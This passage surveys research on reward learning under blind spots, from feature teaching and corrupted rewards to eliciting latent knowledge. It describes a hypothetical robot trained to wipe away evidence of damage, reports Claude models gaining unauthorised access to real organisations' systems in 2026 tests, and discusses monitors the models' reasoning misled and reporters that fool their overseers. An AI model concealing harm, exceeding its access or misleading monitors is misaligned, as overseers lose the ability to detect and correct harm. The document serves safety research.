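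Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a model to predict blind spots from an evaluator's corrections or demonstrations. Demonstrations are harder to interpret because the evaluator and the agent may choose different actions that are both acceptable. The system therefore estimates how noisy the labels are before combining them. It also gives extra weight to the rare examples of blind spots, since a model could otherwise score well by labeling everything safe. When the agent later encounters a likely blind spot, it asks the evaluator what to do.

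One test used a version of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. In the test world some pipes were copper, and flying high near them was dangerous, but the agent couldn't perceive what a pipe was made of. The table gives the results with a simulated evaluator who objected only to serious mistakes.

| How the agent decided when to ask | Reward | Share of steps on which it asked |
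|---|---|---|
| Never asked | −316 | 0% |
| Learned from demonstrations, with the evaluator reviewing each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Learned from demonstrations, treating differences as possible blind spots | −186 | 23% |
| Learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asked | 13 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking on only 14% of steps. But the remaining gap is large, so the agent still made many serious mistakes without asking.

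The agent did worse with the reviewed demonstrations than with no help, even though their labels were more accurate. A skilled evaluator flies low near copper pipes from the start, so the demonstrations never showed the dangerous moments. The review also marked the agent's early differences from the evaluator as harmless, so the agent didn't ask at that stage and ended up flying high. Corrections avoid this problem because the evaluator responds to the agent's own behaviour where it goes wrong.

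This method also works only if the harm correlates with something the agent perceives. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that an agent without the concept of an ambulance might still notice its unusual size or colour. In their other test, a game of catching fruit, the agent couldn't recognise bad fruit, but bad fruit fell only on the right-hand side of the screen, so the agent could learn to ask for help on the right and act alone on the left.

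### When the human has blind spots too

The 2018 study assumed that the evaluator was always right. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) dropped this assumption and let the agent and a human share control. In its driving example, the agent has practised among cars and trucks but has never encountered an ambulance. The human knows about ambulances but drives badly near trucks, and so demonstrates only on roads without trucks.

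Here the agent's sensors do register the important features, but it learned to ignore them because they made no difference in the simulator. The method works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict the human's actions from the demonstrations. If it needs a feature that the agent ignores, such as a nearby ambulance, the agent adds that feature to its representation.
2. Where the human and the agent would act differently in a demonstration and one of these added features is present, the system records a likely blind spot of the agent. If none is present, it treats the difference as a human error.
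3. In the simulator, where the agent is an expert, the system looks for situations in which the human's predicted action would score much worse than the agent's. It records these as likely blind spots of the human.
4. Two further models learn to predict each party's blind spots. At every step, control passes to the party that is less likely to be in one.

In both the driving test and a new version of the fruit game, this shared control scored much higher than either party did alone. It scored close to the best possible hand-off, which the researchers found by training a separate system in the test world itself. Choosing the right features was essential. In one driving test, the trees were green in the simulator but red on the real road. Without the selection step, the system treated the red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the human control.

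The method depends on the parties' blind spots being different. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that every feature needed for safe action belongs to the set that the agent uses or the set that the human uses:

F* ⊂ F_agent ∪ F_human.

The paper's calculation of how common blind spots are makes the same assumption. It divides situations into those where only the agent has a blind spot, those where only the human does, and those where neither does, and requires the three shares to add up to one. This leaves out situations where both have a blind spot, which the paper says it doesn't handle. In those situations, the system would still hand control to the agent or the human, because it has no option to stop.

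The feature must also leave at least a weak trace in the agent's sensors. If a noisy feature picks out 30% of ambulances, the agent can learn to hand over control for those but will drive past the rest.

### How much a missing feature can cost

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) measures how badly an agent can go wrong when it learns from demonstrations but can't perceive some of the features that matter. The paper assumes that a state's true reward is a weighted sum of its features, with the weights, w, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The agent perceives only some of the features, or only certain combinations of them.

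The *teaching risk* is

ρ = the largest value of w · v, over all changes v in the features that the agent can't perceive and whose length is at most 1.

The product w · v is how much the change v alters the reward. The changes the agent can't perceive form the kernel of its view of the world, which is the agent's counterpart to the kernel of the evaluator's beliefs in belief-aware training. If the agent perceives some features fully and others not at all, the teaching risk is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the hidden features. With a weight of 0.8 on a visible feature and −0.6 on a hidden one, the risk is 0.6. If the hidden features don't affect the reward, it is 0.

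Suppose the agent copies the demonstrations perfectly as far as it can perceive. Haug and colleagues prove that its true performance can then differ from the demonstrator's by at most the teaching risk ρ times the distance between the features that the two policies accumulate. A low teaching risk therefore guarantees that the agent performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, while a high one gives no such guarantee.

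Their simplest example has five squares in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent perceives only whether it is on the middle square. A teacher demonstrates the best policy, which is to go right and then alternate between the last two squares, for a long-run average of 0.75 per step. To the agent, this looks the same as going left and alternating between the first two squares, which averages −0.75. The teacher can limit the possible loss by demonstrating a worse policy. If she alternates between the middle square and the one to its right, the only other policy that looks the same to the agent is alternating between the middle square and the one to its left, which averages −0.25.

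Haug and colleagues also prove, under technical conditions, that any positive teaching risk makes the truly best policy look suboptimal to the agent, whatever reward it fits to the features it can observe. For example, the floor robot's best policy is to clean some rooms fast and others slowly. If the robot can't tell the rooms apart, this policy looks like an arbitrary mixture of the two methods, and no single penalty can make the mixture score better than sticking to one method.

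They therefore suggest that the teacher teach features as well as behaviour. In each round, their algorithm teaches the agent whichever available feature lowers the teaching risk most, and the agent then learns from demonstrations again. In simulated grids with 100 true features, where the agent perceived only a few at first, this method worked much better than adding features at random. It did almost as well as trying out every feature on a copy of the agent, which took far longer. The guarantee was pessimistic, since many agents performed well despite a high teaching risk.

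Calculating teaching risk requires a teacher who knows the true reward and exactly what the agent perceives. An evaluator who doesn't realise that the robot can't tell the rooms apart would have no reason to calculate it. Haug and colleagues also point out that giving a machine a new feature may require adding a sensor.

### Teaching the missing feature

Often the agent already has the data it needs and lacks only the feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for a person to teach the agent the missing feature directly. In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and the person pushes the arm away. The robot first estimates β, which measures how reliably people choose the better option, to check whether its existing features can explain the push. If the push looks nearly random given those features, β is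 low, and the robot concludes that it is missing a feature.

It then asks for *feature traces*. The person places the arm where the missing feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and moves it away until the distance feels safe. Each point on this path should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a single trace yields many comparisons. A trace of 39 points, the average in the experiments, gives 741. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons through the same sigmoid formula that RLHF uses. The robot then adds the feature to its list and uses the original push to work out how much weight to give it.

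With ten traces, the arm learned features such as its distance from the table or from a person. Rewards built on these features were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from full demonstrations of the task, however much data each method had. Twelve people new to the method then taught features in a simulator. Their features were far better than random and not significantly worse than an expert's. But the researchers had told the participants which feature to teach, and nearly all the participants had a technical background. Someone who only feels that the robot is doing something wrong may find it harder to produce a trace, especially for a feature as abstract as comfort.

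Later systems let people correct the robot in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which passes a complaint such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" to a language model. The model can write a short piece of code that adds distance to the laptop as a feature. It can also widen the feature to cover all electronic devices and remove features that no longer seem relevant. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each feature matters.

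In seven simulated navigation tasks, scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. ALGAE, a 2024 system that can only add features, scored between 0.59 and 1.00. Much of the difference came from widening, which helps with side effects because one complaint about a laptop can also protect a phone. FLEX continued to perform well on earlier situations over a series of five corrections, although removing features could in principle discard one that matters later. In a study with 12 people, participants rated FLEX above ALGAE for avoiding unintended consequences. However, FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, and the researchers expect it to fail for unusual personal preferences.

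Two other systems from 2026 help when the robot represents a feature but is uncertain whether it matters. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that people keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. A person whose demonstrations pass the laptop at very different distances may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot says it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. In tests with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after only watching the robot. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which comparisons to show people. Both systems assume a list of candidate features, so neither could discover a feature that isn't on it.

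Even the methods that create features have to compute them from data the robot already receives. The arm could learn to avoid the laptop because the laptop's position was among the 27 numbers describing the scene. Without the position, the arm could at most have learned from the same traces to avoid a certain part of the table, which would have been wrong as soon as someone moved the laptop. FLEX similarly works from text descriptions of the objects around the robot.

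If the floor robot has a plan of the building, an evaluator's complaint about a ruined ceiling could teach it to check for a feature such as "there is a flat below". If it has no plan and no other way to tell what is beneath a room, the complaint can only change its average penalty across rooms. Someone would then have to give it the plan, answer its questions about each room, or change the building so that the solvent can't get through.

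## What happens when neither the agent nor the evaluator can see the effect?

Giving the floor robot a plan, answering its questions or changing the building all require someone who knows that there is a flat below. The shared-control method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues also excludes the case where nobody knows, because it assumes that the agent or the human has access to every feature that matters. But suppose the robot has no such help and no sensor in the flat below, and its evaluator sees only a video of which method it used. The solvent still seeps through after 20% of fast cleanings, and neither the robot nor the evaluator finds out.

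What the robot learns then depends on q, the probability that the evaluator gives to seepage after a fast cleaning. Fast cleaning looks worth 10 − 30q to them and slow cleaning is worth 8, so the fast method looks better whenever q is below 1/15. With β = 1, the sigmoid formula turns these values into choices:

| Evaluator's q | What fast cleaning looks worth | How often they prefer it to slow cleaning |
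|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 62% |
| 1/15 | 8 | 50% |
| 0.2 (the true rate) | 4 | 2% |

More labels don't correct a mistaken q. If q is 0.05, 100 comparisons measure the evaluator's preference for fast cleaning with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and 10,000 comparisons reduce that to half a point. With more comparisons, the estimate gets closer to 62%, but the rate would be 2% if the evaluator knew the real risk. Watching more cleanings doesn't correct q either, because the video is the same with or without seepage. Even a perfect reasoner who had watched a thousand fast cleanings, about 200 of which ruined a ceiling, would have no reason to change q.

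Belief-aware training can't fix this, even if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the returns. It requires a fuller record than the evaluator's, and the robot's record doesn't show the seepage either.

### Being right without seeing

An evaluator with the correct q of 0.2 values every fast cleaning at 4, which is 6 too low when nothing seeps and 24 too high when the solvent ruins the ceiling. But these errors cancel on average, since 0.8 × 6 and 0.2 × 24 both equal 4.8, so the robot learns to clean slowly.

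This is a simple example of Lang and colleagues' result that J_obs equals J for an evaluator who knows the policy and the world and reasons perfectly. They prove it by averaging such an evaluator's beliefs over all the observations the policy produces, which gives the true probability of every sequence of events. The floor robot's evaluator needs less knowledge than the theorem assumes, because the video shows which method the robot used and they only have to know how often that method causes seepage.

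Since videos can't supply that knowledge, however many there are, it has to come from somewhere else, such as a chemist, a warning on the bottle or a visit to the flat below. Someone who inspected the ceiling after each of 30 fast cleanings, with repairs in between, would find damage six times on average. They would have only a 4% chance of finding it at most twice and so estimating the risk at 1/15 or lower.

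### How training can hide harm that the agent doesn't represent

An agent can learn to conceal damage without representing the damage internally. Suppose the solvent leaves a pale mark on the skirting board whenever it seeps through. The evaluator can see the mark in the video and knows what it means, but the robot's sensors register only the robot's position and cleaning method. Suppose also that the robot sometimes finishes with an extra pass along the walls, which happens to wipe the mark away. An evaluator who sees no mark assumes that no solvent seeped through.

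| What the robot does | True value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans slowly | 8 | 8 |
| Cleans fast | 4 | 4 |
| Cleans fast, then makes the extra pass | 4 | 10 |

Without the extra pass, this evaluator would teach the robot to clean slowly. With it, training goes as follows:

1. Early on, the robot varies its behaviour at random, so some of its fast cleanings end with the extra pass.
2. The reward model, which receives the video, gives a score of −20 to one in five of the fast cleanings without the pass, and a score of 10 to every fast cleaning with it.
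3. The learning algorithm makes fast cleaning with the extra pass more likely, because higher scores follow it on average.

The result is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator's average overestimation rises from 0 to 6 and J_obs rises from 8 to 10 compared with slow cleaning. This happens even though the robot represents neither the seepage nor the mark.

Lang and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state, but the core of their proof compares two policies and doesn't depend on what the agent perceives. The argument therefore also applies to an agent with poor sensors, as long as the comparison is with the best policy that such an agent could follow. The robot with the extra pass is hypothetical. The closest known case among trained systems is the NetHack agent that ate the yellow mold.

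### What optimisation does to values left out of the reward

If the evaluator has never thought about the flat below, q is 0 and the learned reward leaves out ceilings. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens to things people value when an agent optimises a reward that omits them. Lang and colleagues point out that a reward based on an evaluator's limited information could have such omissions.

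In the model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and the person prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute can mean less of another. The robot's reward covers only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step to maximize that reward.

By Theorem 1, if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources for an attribute that the reward covers, so the process would not yet have converged.

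Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the reward covers only revenue and quality, the system raises these two at the expense of the others. The total climbs to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls to 14.1 when revenue and quality reach 7.07 each and the others reach zero. Someone who checked the total only early on would conclude that the system was working well.

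The loss in this example is limited, but Theorem 2 gives conditions under which it has no limit:

- If the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either physically impossible or worse than any given level of utility. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact.) This holds, roughly, when each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses as it grows.
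- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- The robot keeps optimising until its reward approaches the highest possible value.

Under these conditions, utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the reward includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the first condition is necessary. Without it, the robot could optimise some incomplete reward, along some path, without causing unlimited loss.

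To illustrate these conditions, suppose the floor robot can vary the strength of its solvent. Strength 0 is the slow method and strength 1 is the usual fast one. At strength x, the cleaning is worth 8 + 2√x, and the chance of seepage is 20% times x, capped at 100%.

| Strength of solvent | Value of the cleaning | Chance of seepage | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0% | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 20% | 4 |
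| 2 | 10.8 | 40% | −1.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 80% | −12 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 100% | −17.5 |

If the reward omits the ceiling, it is always higher for stronger solvent. At strength 5 the damage is certain, and stronger solvent can't make it worse, so the loss stops growing. The loss can grow without limit only if something can keep deteriorating, such as the health of a growing number of people who breathe the fumes. Causing the harm must also increase the reward. If stronger solvent cleaned no better, optimisation would not increase the strength.

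Varying the solvent's strength also shows why Lang and colleagues require the evaluator to know the agent's exact policy. Suppose the evaluator correctly puts the risk at 20% for the usual solvent but can't tell from the video how strong the solvent is. They subtract 6 from the value of every fast cleaning, so at strength x the fast method looks worth 2 + 2√x, which exceeds the slow method's 8 once x passes 9. At strength 10, fast cleaning looks worth 8.3 but is really worth −15.7. The evaluator's q was right for the robot's original behaviour, but training can change that behaviour so that q is no longer right.

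Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute constant while it optimises the rest, so any gain in reward is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. In the second, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either switches the robot off or gives it a new reward that covers whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. If the robot might waste resources, the best guaranteed outcome is a gain of zero, which the person gets by switching it off at once.

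A robot that can't sense the ceiling can't check that it is keeping the ceiling's condition constant, and the person can't update the reward for damage they never see. The remaining option is to optimise less hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting optimisation power for this reason.

### When any piece of feedback might be wrong

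Lang and colleagues' theory uses the evaluator's beliefs to connect their judgements to the true return. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) starts without any such connection. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent receives an observed reward that a *corruption function* may have altered. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, where its reward sensor short-circuits. An evaluator who approves of a cleaning that ruined a ceiling causes the same kind of mismatch between observed and true reward.

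"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent's performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start. Theorem 11 of the paper shows that if any reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent receives identical data in both worlds, so it behaves identically. Suppose the floor robot always observes a reward of 1 for fast cleaning and 0 for slow cleaning. These rewards may be accurate, or both may be inverted. If the robot cleans fast a fraction p of the time, its average regret per cleaning is 1 − p if the rewards are accurate and p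 if they are inverted, so it is at least one half in one of the two worlds. A robot that tosses a coin each time has an average regret of exactly one half in both, and no way of learning from this feedback can guarantee less.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. It also holds for an agent with poorer sensors, because an agent that sees the state can do everything that one with poorer sensors can.

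Everitt and colleagues say the result is unsurprising, since the observed reward may be unrelated to the true one. The result shows that learning from feedback always depends on some assumption about how the feedback can go wrong. They therefore try some helpful assumptions: that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common.

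An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can still do almost as badly as possible. In a world with ten states where corruption might occur, its long-run regret can reach 0.9 per step. After exploring, the agent prefers one state because of its observed reward, but its data also fit a world where that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward. This can happen with only two corrupt states.

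#### Feedback from independent sources

These failures arise because the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the state corrupts the feedback, the agent has no other feedback to check it against. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *decoupled* feedback, where the agent can learn about a state's reward from outside that state. For example, a person might carefully evaluate a situation the agent is not in, or the agent might use stories to learn what people value.

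Their Theorem 19 states that the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- The agent can observe its reward from a state that is known to be free of corruption.
- The agent can observe its reward from more than 2k states, of which at most k are corrupt.

The second condition works by majority vote. If at most two sources are corrupt, five reports on the same state include at least three correct ones, which all agree.

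However, the votes must not share an error. Everitt and colleagues note that, without limits on the corruption, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corrupt sources from one where all of them are corrupt in a consistent way. If five evaluators watch the same video of the floor robot and all believe that solvents never seep through floors, they would all give the same wrong answer, and adding more evaluators like them wouldn't help. Everitt and colleagues intend their limit on corruption mainly for faulty sensors, and suggest that systematic human misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

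A single report from the downstairs neighbour, or an accurate account of the same solvent ruining a ceiling in another building, would be more useful than all of these votes. Decoupled feedback helps with an unseen effect because someone else has observed an effect of the same kind.

### Inferring the hidden state

An agent that can't see an effect might still infer it from indirect signs. When solvent seeps through the floor, for instance, the robot might suck up slightly less liquid than it put down. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, by Reza Zolnouri and Semih Cayci, analyses how well a system can learn a reward when it has to infer the hidden state from such signs.

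The system first learns a model of how the hidden state changes and what observations each state tends to produce. It then tracks the probability of every possible state through each recorded sequence of events. At each step it uses the model to predict the next state, then raises the probability of states that fit the new observation and lowers the rest. Finally, it fits a reward to human comparisons, using these probabilities in place of the states.

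Theorem 6.9 bounds the error in the learned reward by the sum of three terms:

- The *statistical error* comes from having a limited number of comparisons, N, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.
- The *model-mismatch error* comes from mistakes in the inferred probabilities, which arise because the learned model of the world is inexact.
- The *regularisation error* comes from a mathematical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons say little about some features.

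More comparisons directly reduce only the statistical error. With the adjustment that the theorem uses, the other two terms both scale with √ε, where ε is the average error in the inferred probabilities. If all constants are 1 and ε is 0.01, each of these terms is about 0.1. The statistical error is also 0.1 with 100 comparisons and falls to 0.01 with 10,000, but the other two terms stay at about 0.1. At that point, a better model of the world would help far more than asking the evaluator for more comparisons.

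This bound shows that feedback alone can't improve the guarantee past a certain point. Because it is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that the last two errors must remain.

The guarantee also requires the observations and the evaluator to meet several conditions, most of which do not hold in the case of the floor robot with no trace of seepage.

To show that the system can learn its model of the world from records of observations and actions, Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the observations carry information about every part of the model. If the robot recovers less liquid after seepage, its records contain some information about how often the solvent seeps. If seepage changes neither the video nor any sensor reading, every possible rate of seepage fits the records equally well.

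The analysis starts from a learned model that is already close to the true one and shows how to refine it. A model that leaves out the flat below would not be close enough.

*The world forgets its past quickly enough.* Errors in the inferred probabilities can otherwise build up over time. Zolnouri and Cayci require

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1,

where κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the world starts from different states, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations from different states overlap. Both lie between 0 and 1. But a ruined ceiling stays ruined and, as long as the robot cleans slowly, an intact one stays intact. These two starting points never lead to the same next state, so κ_P is 0 and the left-hand side is at least 1 whatever the observations are. Lasting damage is therefore outside the guarantee. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can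 be too strict for worlds that change slowly or almost predictably, so inference may still work there without the guarantee.

*The evaluator's choices reflect correct beliefs.* The evaluator's comparisons have to follow the sigmoid formula, using the probabilities that the true model of the world gives. An evaluator who puts the risk of seepage at 5% when it is 20% violates this condition, and none of the three error terms accounts for the mistake.

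Zolnouri and Cayci note that any other source of sufficiently accurate probabilities could replace the learned model in the reward-learning step. The 20% could come from a model built by people who have studied solvents and floors, rather than from the robot's own records, just as knowledge of freezing pipes could help the heating controller. The evaluator would still need to judge the risk correctly. Otherwise, the robot would combine a sound estimate of how often seepage happens with a poor estimate of how bad it is.

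### Tests that reached real systems

A series of incidents in 2026 comes close to the case where neither side sees the effect, although both had access to evidence of it. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Each test asked a model to retrieve a secret piece of information from a machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access. In fact it did, because of a misconfiguration inside a third party's test environment, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. (The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, in which testers had connected the model to the internet deliberately.)

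The evaluators had missed the internet connection. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a fuller assessment that its first search had covered about 141,000 test records but overlooked another set of tests that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, which the company found only in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

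The models had plenty of evidence that they were dealing with real systems. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from that run, without its context, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of it to be a likely sign of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its steps, treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in the rest.

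The main difficulty was therefore not noticing the evidence, and stronger evidence didn't solve the problem either. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real. At one point in the run, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. When a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

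The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. An internal research model tested whether its environment was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays it continued.

Anthropic identified two problems, biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task, and found no attempt to conceal anything. This revised its July account, which attributed the attacks to the models' belief that the targets were part of a simulation. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said.

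The incidents don't show that training selected for overlooking harm. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in reinforcement learning records, but such examples didn't become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause.

These incidents show how an agent's mistake can mislead its evaluator. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Such a monitor is not an independent source in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, since its verdict can depend on the account it is supposed to check. Anthropic has since given METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access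 to its records and staff so METR can investigate the incidents independently.

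## Could the AI be asked what its evaluators did not see?

A model's account can leave out things the model has the information to report, as the attack by Claude Mythos 5 showed. *Latent knowledge* is information that a model holds internally and uses for its predictions but doesn't report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report it truthfully. A solution would let evaluators ask an AI about effects they didn't see.

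### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, pose the problem with an AI that guards a diamond. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their report, works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. The vault has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves, which are too complicated for a person to operate. The AI operates them as follows:

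1. A *predictor* receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video scores well.

The search may find a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake or makes the camera show a false picture. The predicted video looks perfect, so the system chooses that sequence. Like RLHF, this search selects for how good the results look.

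The predictor could predict what the camera would show after the tampering only if its calculations took the tampering into account. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore propose adding a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answers were truthful, people could reject any plan that falsifies the camera's image, even if they didn't understand how the plan worked.

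People don't know the right answers in the hard cases, so they can't train the reporter on them. They can instead train it on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that the reporter stays honest in the hard ones.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

To show how this could fail, Christiano, Cotra and Xu suppose that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The person has a different net in mind. For instance, the predictor may have one variable for each point in space, giving what is at that point, while the person has a single variable for where the diamond is. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

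- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It looks through the points in space until it finds the diamond, then reports the location.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
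|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes the diamond | A picture sliding into view | No | No |
| A thief swaps in a perfect fake between two frames | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain cases like the first three, where people can tell what happened. Training lowers the reporter's *loss*, which measures how far its answers are from people's labels. Both reporters match every label, so they have the same loss, and training on these data does not favor the honest one.

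Adding the fourth case would make things worse, because the people labelling it would see a diamond and answer "yes", so the direct translator's "no" would be marked wrong. If people mislabel 10 questions out of 1,000, a perfect direct translator matches 990 labels and a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000.

Lang and Forré's version of belief-aware training needs a human simulator to represent the evaluator's beliefs, but such a model does harm when people mistake its answers for the truth.

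### Three remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano, Cotra and Xu test remedies in a game. A *builder* proposes a way to train the reporter, and a *breaker* describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. A single plausible counterexample is enough to reject the remedy, because the researchers want a method that works however training shapes the predictor.

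One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who checks three others finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong, but one that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred, gets it right. The second reporter fits the new data as well as the direct translator does, but it still fails if the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows. Labels from someone who inspects the flat below the floor robot would have the same limit. They could produce a reporter that predicts what an inspector would find. That reporter would be right about stained ceilings but wrong about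 fumes that inspectors don't notice.

Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator needs a whole model of how a person thinks, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, so the translator is simpler when the predictor is small. But as the predictor grows, translation can become more complicated without any obvious limit, while the person being simulated stays the same. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, even a rule for counting the people in a room could be very long.

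The third remedy penalises the reporter for reading the predictor's late calculations. The predictor computes where the diamond is before it produces the final video, so the penalty should favour the translator. The counterexample is a careful thief who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either what is true or what people will believe therefore finishes early and says that the diamond is there.

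### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ELK proposals. To win, a proposal had to deal with every counterexample ARC had listed so far, so a prize didn't mean anyone had solved ELK. ARC received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered.

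The most popular prize-winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help more than a human simulator's answers. But the reporter could pass information in code through its choice of words or its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. To prevent this, some entries limited the wording and required the answers to be consistent. ARC replied that a reporter might still encode information by choosing among the many stories that fit the video.

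Another winning proposal used continuity. Suppose a thief puts up a false screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The human simulator's answer flips at that attempt, although almost nothing in the vault has changed since the previous one, so training could penalise abrupt changes. However, the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. An honest reporter's answers would then jump too, because an edit as small as adding the word "not" can make a sentence describe a very different world.

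These counterexamples show that a remedy can fail, but not how often it would. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that such situations may never come up in practice. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also thought that even the simplest methods deserved more exploration. Experiments are needed to find out how those methods perform on trained models. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

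### From questions to explanations

Later in 2022, Christiano described a different approach in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, one that doesn't require translating the predictor's concepts. Researchers would first collect cases where the diamond appears on camera and really is there. They would then look inside the predictor to explain why it predicts a steady image of a diamond in those cases. For a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation still applies. Normally the image is steady because the camera picks up light from a stable object. That explanation fails if the image is steady because a thief swapped in a fake that matches the original.

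This works only if one can tell the two causes apart. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, published that December, Christiano used prime numbers to illustrate how telling them apart might be impossible. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a and seeing whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, and a number that passes is almost always prime. But a few composite numbers also pass for every a, such as 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a factor, all happen to divide 560.

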